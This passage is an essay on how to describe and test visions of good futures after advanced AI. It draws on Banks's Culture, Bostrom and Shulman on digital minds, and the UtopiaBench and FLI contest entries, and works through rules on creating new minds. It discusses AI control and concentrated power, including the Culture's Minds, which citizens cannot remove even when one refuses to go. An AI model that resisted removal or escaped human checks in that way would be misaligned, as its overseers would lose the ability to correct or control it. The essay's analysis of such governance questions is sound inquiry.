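Citizens of the Culture can vote on almost anything, but they can't dismiss a Mind that refuses to go. A useful description would follow one such dispute to its end, including who would act if the rulers ignored the result. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that several groups in society should jointly supervise any autonomous army or security force, so that nobody can use it for a coup. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds most visions ambiguous about whether humans keep making important decisions, become protected beneficiaries of cleverer systems, or turn into something else, though some readers would choose between futures on that point alone.

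Banks says the Culture's AIs want to live and to understand things because other AIs designed them that way, but he doesn't describe any outside check on the designers. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI works out what humanity would want if it knew more, does better on this point. Its safeguards, listed in the survey, include a "Last Judge" who can veto the outcome and a chance to stop before anything irreversible happens. These could fail too, but readers can at least ask what would happen if the Last Judge made a mistake or took a bribe.

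When two groups claim the same holy site, the standard answer is a lottery, but according to the survey, nobody has specified how to set one up or enforce it. Believers who think God gave them the site may not accept the result, so a description should include what the losers get and what happens if they refuse to leave.

Status is a little easier to share. In a town of 1,000 people with one ranking that everyone cares about, only ten can be in the top ten, but 100 unrelated hobbies would create 1,000 top-ten places, enough for everybody. The world of artists and gamers behind Karnofsky's third door works partly like this, because some creations have passionate fans but none pleases everyone. It would work less well if people still envied whoever had the most fans overall.

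Karnofsky expected some readers to object that art and games aren't meaningful enough and to prefer something like saving lives. He replied that most people don't save lives today, and that those who do aren't noticeably happier or more fulfilled. This is a fair answer for most people, but it doesn't help someone who has built their life around rescuing others. A useful description should include at least one person like that and say what they do instead.

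Communities with incompatible values may include humans and digital minds (minds that run on computers). *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Suppose these minds receive 99.99% of everything and humans receive 0.01%. If only total well-being matters, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For humans, it might still be more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so large. Shulman and Bostrom say it is harder to stop either side from later trampling the other than to describe such a future. So a description should explain what would protect the humans' 0.01% once they were heavily outnumbered.

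The question about mistakes comes from proposals to give each person an AI that works out their considered wishes and bargains for them. The survey points out that such a system has no way to catch an error that everybody makes at once, as most people once did about slavery. But a society that changes too easily is also dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman worry that digital minds could have wars and revolutions far more often than humans do. If these minds think 1,000 times as fast as humans and have one revolution per century of their own time, a revolution will happen about every five weeks of ours. A human would have to survive 800 of them to reach 80. They therefore want extremely stable peace and protection for property, but the same stability could preserve a terrible mistake. A useful description has to specify which rules people can change and how long changing them takes.

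### A dated path, or the destination first

Some people would deliberately leave out only the question of how the world gets there. This dispute arose as soon as *UtopiaBench* appeared. One reader wanted every entry to tackle alignment and concentrated power, and thought *Machines of Loving Grace* shouldn't qualify because it cheerfully shows a world where the problems are already over. Dates would help, because if poverty has vanished and everything is suddenly fine in 2035, anyone can see that the account of 2034 is missing something.

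*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* gives a broader reason for describing the transition. Before the world settles into any stable arrangement, there will probably be a period when AI does more and more of the AI research, the means of making large agreements are unfinished, and it is undecided who will hold power. People might compete for position before abundance arrives. Choices made in that period could decide which future follows, so a vision that starts afterwards leaves out the part people can influence most.

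One reader of *UtopiaBench* also made a good case for comparing futures before anyone knows how to reach them. The reader argued that people are getting better at making plans, so they can reasonably set goals they can't yet plan for. A plan can also solve one problem and leave the next for later.

This defence covers fewer visions than it seems to. The same reader thought that "cure cancer" didn't meet even the looser standard, because it's hard to believe in a world where things go well but people forget to cure cancer. A destination is informative only if the future could plausibly have turned out otherwise. A list of medical benefits therefore fails both standards, but a detailed account of who may create new minds could meet the looser one without giving any dates.

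The site's creator offered to mark which entries discuss the path, so that voters could filter them, and the reader who had demanded a path accepted this. That is enough for a website, but someone deciding what to aim for needs to know both how good each future would be and how likely an attempt to reach it is to succeed. Suppose future A would be worth 100 points and future B 60, and that an attempt to reach A has a 1% chance of success while an attempt to reach B has a 50% chance. If failure is worth nothing, trying for A is worth 1 point and trying for B is worth 30, so B is the better plan even though A is the better future. If B were worth only 1 point, trying for it would be worth half a point, and A would be the better plan. The same person doesn't have to estimate both the value of a future and the chance of reaching it.

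A complete path is probably too much to ask. One reader of *UtopiaBench* tried to have Claude simulate the ten years after the gentler ending of *AI 2027* and found there was far too much to model. According to the survey, transitions are very hard to reason about, which is probably why most visions skip them. Dates don't guarantee an honest account either. *To Light*, the contest's winner, had a full timeline, but its author admitted that part of it was a joke.

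A reasonable compromise, again a synthesis, is for every description to cover alignment and power, because they are part of the destination as well as the route. The reader who tried the simulation also asked whether a world counts as a utopia if its people are alive but a permanent oversight committee rules them. Answering that requires knowing who is in charge. The description can leave the rest of the route for later, as long as it states what has to be true for such a society to last.

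The survey suggests some of those assumptions. It argues that people who seem to disagree about visions often disagree about a few underlying questions, including whether attack will be easier than defence and whether a clever enough mind could discover moral truths. For example, someone might describe a society of a thousand independent habitats. If defence is easy, this could be lovely. But suppose any habitat could destroy all the others, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that nobody tries is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, in one year, and only about 50% over seven years. A reader who expects attack to be easy would reject this society however pleasant its daily life was, so the description should make clear at the start that it depends on defence being easy.

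### A worked example: who may create new minds

In the survey, most visions treat AIs as tools, threats or infrastructure rather than as beings whose own lives might matter, so their writers have little reason to include rules about creating AIs. The Culture has a convention that each person gives birth to one child, but a critic noticed that somebody could still raise an army of clones. The following numbers use the Culture as an illustration and don't come from Banks or from any paper on digital minds.

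Suppose one digital citizen makes ten copies of itself, each copy makes ten more, and so on. Generation *n* has 10ⁿ members, so the fourteenth has a hundred trillion, more than three times the Culture's population of thirty trillion. If each of the galaxy's hundred billion or so stars had one Orbital, and copies needed as much room as humans, the lineage would run out of room in its 22nd generation.

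At 30 years per generation, passing thirty trillion would take 420 years, a little longer than a normal life in the Culture. If the minds copied themselves once a day, it would take two weeks, given enough computers. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to build hardware quickly for as long as its output pays for it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, lists energy as a possible limit, but says it may become a bottleneck only once there are many digital minds.

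Shulman and Bostrom point out that fast copying would quickly cause problems for democracy and a universal income. In this example, the fourteenth generation would have 77% of the votes in a referendum. A fund that could pay thirty trillion people a full income could then pay everyone only 23% of a full income, and one generation later only 3%. At least three kinds of rule could prevent these problems.

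The simplest option is a cap. Shulman and Bostrom mention reproductive permits, which a government could hand out by quota. The wording would matter a great deal. If each mind may make only one copy in its existence, a lineage in which nobody dies gains one member per generation. But the lineage doubles every generation if each mind may make one copy per generation, and it passes thirty trillion in its 45th. The main drawback of a cap is that it would also restrict people who would have looked after ten children well. Somebody would also have to count everyone's copies and decide whether an exact copy is a new person or more of the same one, which Shulman and Bostrom say may be unclear.

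The second possibility is that every creator owes each new mind an endowment large enough to support it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that parents could post a bond before creating offspring. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* supports the principle. It argues that developers will owe support to the digital minds they create, but that the law may have to make them provide it because, unlike parents, they have no biological urge to do so.

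Suppose the founder's family can endow 1,000 minds. The first two generations use up 110 endowments, and the remaining 890 won't cover the third, so growth stops until the family earns more. This rule protects the new minds and leaves most people free to have children, but rich families can have more descendants than poor ones. Digital minds may also need very little energy. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. Requiring an endowment might then hardly slow a rich family's growth.

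Such a lineage could still outvote everyone else, so the endowment would need a separate rule about voting. Under one proposal from Shulman and Bostrom, people who copy themselves must share their vote with the copies. A hundred trillion copies would then have a single vote between them, which protects everyone else but leaves each copy with almost no say in how it lives. The Culture has no money, so it would also need some form of property in energy or computers before anyone could owe an endowment, and trustees or courts to hold the endowment.

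The last option is to require a licence to create new minds. Bostrom and Shulman want rules to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives, whether because of how others treat them or because of how they are made. A licensing board could check this in advance. But it would also decide which kinds of mind may exist, and so who votes in future, and a corrupt board could turn down anyone likely to produce dissidents. Licensing alone wouldn't limit numbers, because a hundred trillion happy minds would all qualify. The board would need an appeals court and a way for citizens to remove its members.

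All these rules depend on knowing what is happening inside computers. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would have to be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned machines. They suggest a digital inspector that can see everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. That could protect privacy better than a human police officer, but somebody would have to run the inspectors. In the Culture it would presumably be the Minds, whose power is already the hardest to check.

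A local rule may also just move the problem. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* warns that limits in one place could drive developers to create digital minds elsewhere. A habitat could secede from the Culture, as the Peace faction did, and its residents could then copy minds without limit. The Culture couldn't simply delete the illegal copies, since it counts the total loss of an AI's personality as murder. Bostrom and Shulman think it might be acceptable to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that their creators have less to gain, but this would penalize the copies for a crime they didn't commit.

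An endowment combined with vote-sharing looks like the best place to start, with a cap in reserve in case rich lineages grow too fast, though other people might reasonably prefer a different mixture. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing whether a rule is fair by asking whether humans would accept it for themselves. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would probably agree to some limit. Few people are working on such rules yet. *Digital minds governance*, a project that interviewed 29 experts between February and April 2026, says the field barely exists.

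### Ways to write and test a description

People have tried some of the methods below, but nobody seems to have compared how well they work. Combining them is another task of synthesis.

Writers could produce several contrasting descriptions, as Karnofsky did with his four doors. A stricter version would keep the society the same and change a single rule. For example, a writer could describe the same Orbital three times, first with a cap on births, then with an endowment, and then with a licence. If readers preferred one version, it would probably be because of the rule rather than the setting.

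Each description should include ordinary days, as the contest entries did. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre gave the example of somebody getting into a self-driving car. A forecast might only mention that such cars exist, but a story raises the questions of who owns the car, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on them.

Aguirre also said that a similar exercise had led to two published papers. In 2019 about 40 or 50 people met to build an imaginary world under similar rules, and they came up with AI assistants that have a duty to act in their user's interest, like the duty doctors and lawyers have to the people they serve. He doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought of the idea otherwise. This is an organiser's account of his own event, but it describes a concrete result.

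The contest's rules didn't require anyone in the stories to be unhappy. Contented people have little reason to notice how their society works, so at least one story should follow a day in the life of someone who is losing out. On an Orbital with birth licences, this might be a woman whose application the board rejected because it thought her child would be lonely. The writer would then have to decide who hears her appeal and whether her neighbours take her side. Le Guin follows such a character throughout *The Dispossessed*, which is much of the reason readers understand Anarres so well.

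A description also needs readers who try to find its flaws. According to *UtopiaBench*, people in AI safety already write short scenarios of disaster and then look for weaknesses in them. A contest for good futures could do the same and pay for successful objections as well as for worlds. Critics should have to name a person who suffers, or explain step by step how somebody could seize power, because someone who assumes that every good society has a hidden victim can object to anything. The writer would then either change the society or openly accept the problem.

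Finally, readers could judge a society without knowing which of its members they would be. This idea, the veil of ignorance, comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and a reader of *UtopiaBench* suggested it for the site's AI judge. If Omelas has 100,000 people, a reader behind the veil has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the child in the basement. Someone who cares only about their average prospects might accept that chance, but someone who looks first at the worst position, as Rawls recommended, would refuse it.

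Digital minds make this test harder to apply. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead to outdated minds being frequently deleted and immediately replaced with newer ones. A society might have 1,000 people and one computer that starts a new mind every morning and deletes the previous one. Over a year, it would contain 1,365 lives, 365 of which last a single day. If every life counts equally, a reader has a 27% chance of being one of the short-lived minds. If every hour of life counts equally, the chance is about 0.1%, so the same society could look cruel or almost perfect depending on the method.

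Asking the inhabitants wouldn't settle whether their lives are good, because somebody could design the short-lived minds to be delighted with their one day. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Readers behind the veil should therefore judge each life by their own values as well as those of whoever lives it.

### The Culture and a contest world against the list

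*Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, was a second-place entry in the Future of Life Institute's contest and makes a good contrast with the Culture. In its world, governments compete to improve themselves with AI and with prediction markets, where people bet on what a policy would do. After military AIs nearly start a war by accident in 2038, the great powers merge their leading AI projects into one effort to solve alignment. The ratings in the table are a judgement and don't come from any source.

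| Question | The Culture | *Peace Through Prophecy* |
|---|---|---|
| Power and removal | Partly: citizens vote, but can't force out a Mind | Partly: governments jointly control the best AIs, and only some of them face elections |
| The AIs' aims | Partly: AIs design other AIs, with no outside check | Partly: rival teams test each other's methods, but the work isn't finished |
| Goods that stay scarce | Partly: manners, and favours in return for concert tickets | Partly: land taxes, and towns for people with a shared interest |
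| New minds | Partly: one child each by convention, with no stated limit on copies | Hardly: limits on building advanced AI exist only for safety |
| What people do | Yes: games, art, travel and good works | Yes: ambitious building projects, or paid hobbies |
| Incompatible communities | Yes: whole habitats can secede, along with their Minds | Partly: experimental cities and provinces |
| Correcting mistakes | Partly: sex changes reveal unfair treatment, but nobody can check the Minds | Partly: markets test each law against an index that politicians choose |
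| The path | Hardly: the first Minds' kindness has no explanation | Yes: year by year, though it depends on luck |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because one serious enough failure can ruin a society that does well on everything else. The table is more useful for showing where each world needs work. The Culture is strongest on how people live thousands of years after the dangerous period, and *Peace Through Prophecy* is strongest on the first two decades. Someone who joined the two would still have to describe the years in between, when AIs only slightly cleverer than people turn into Minds that nobody can remove.
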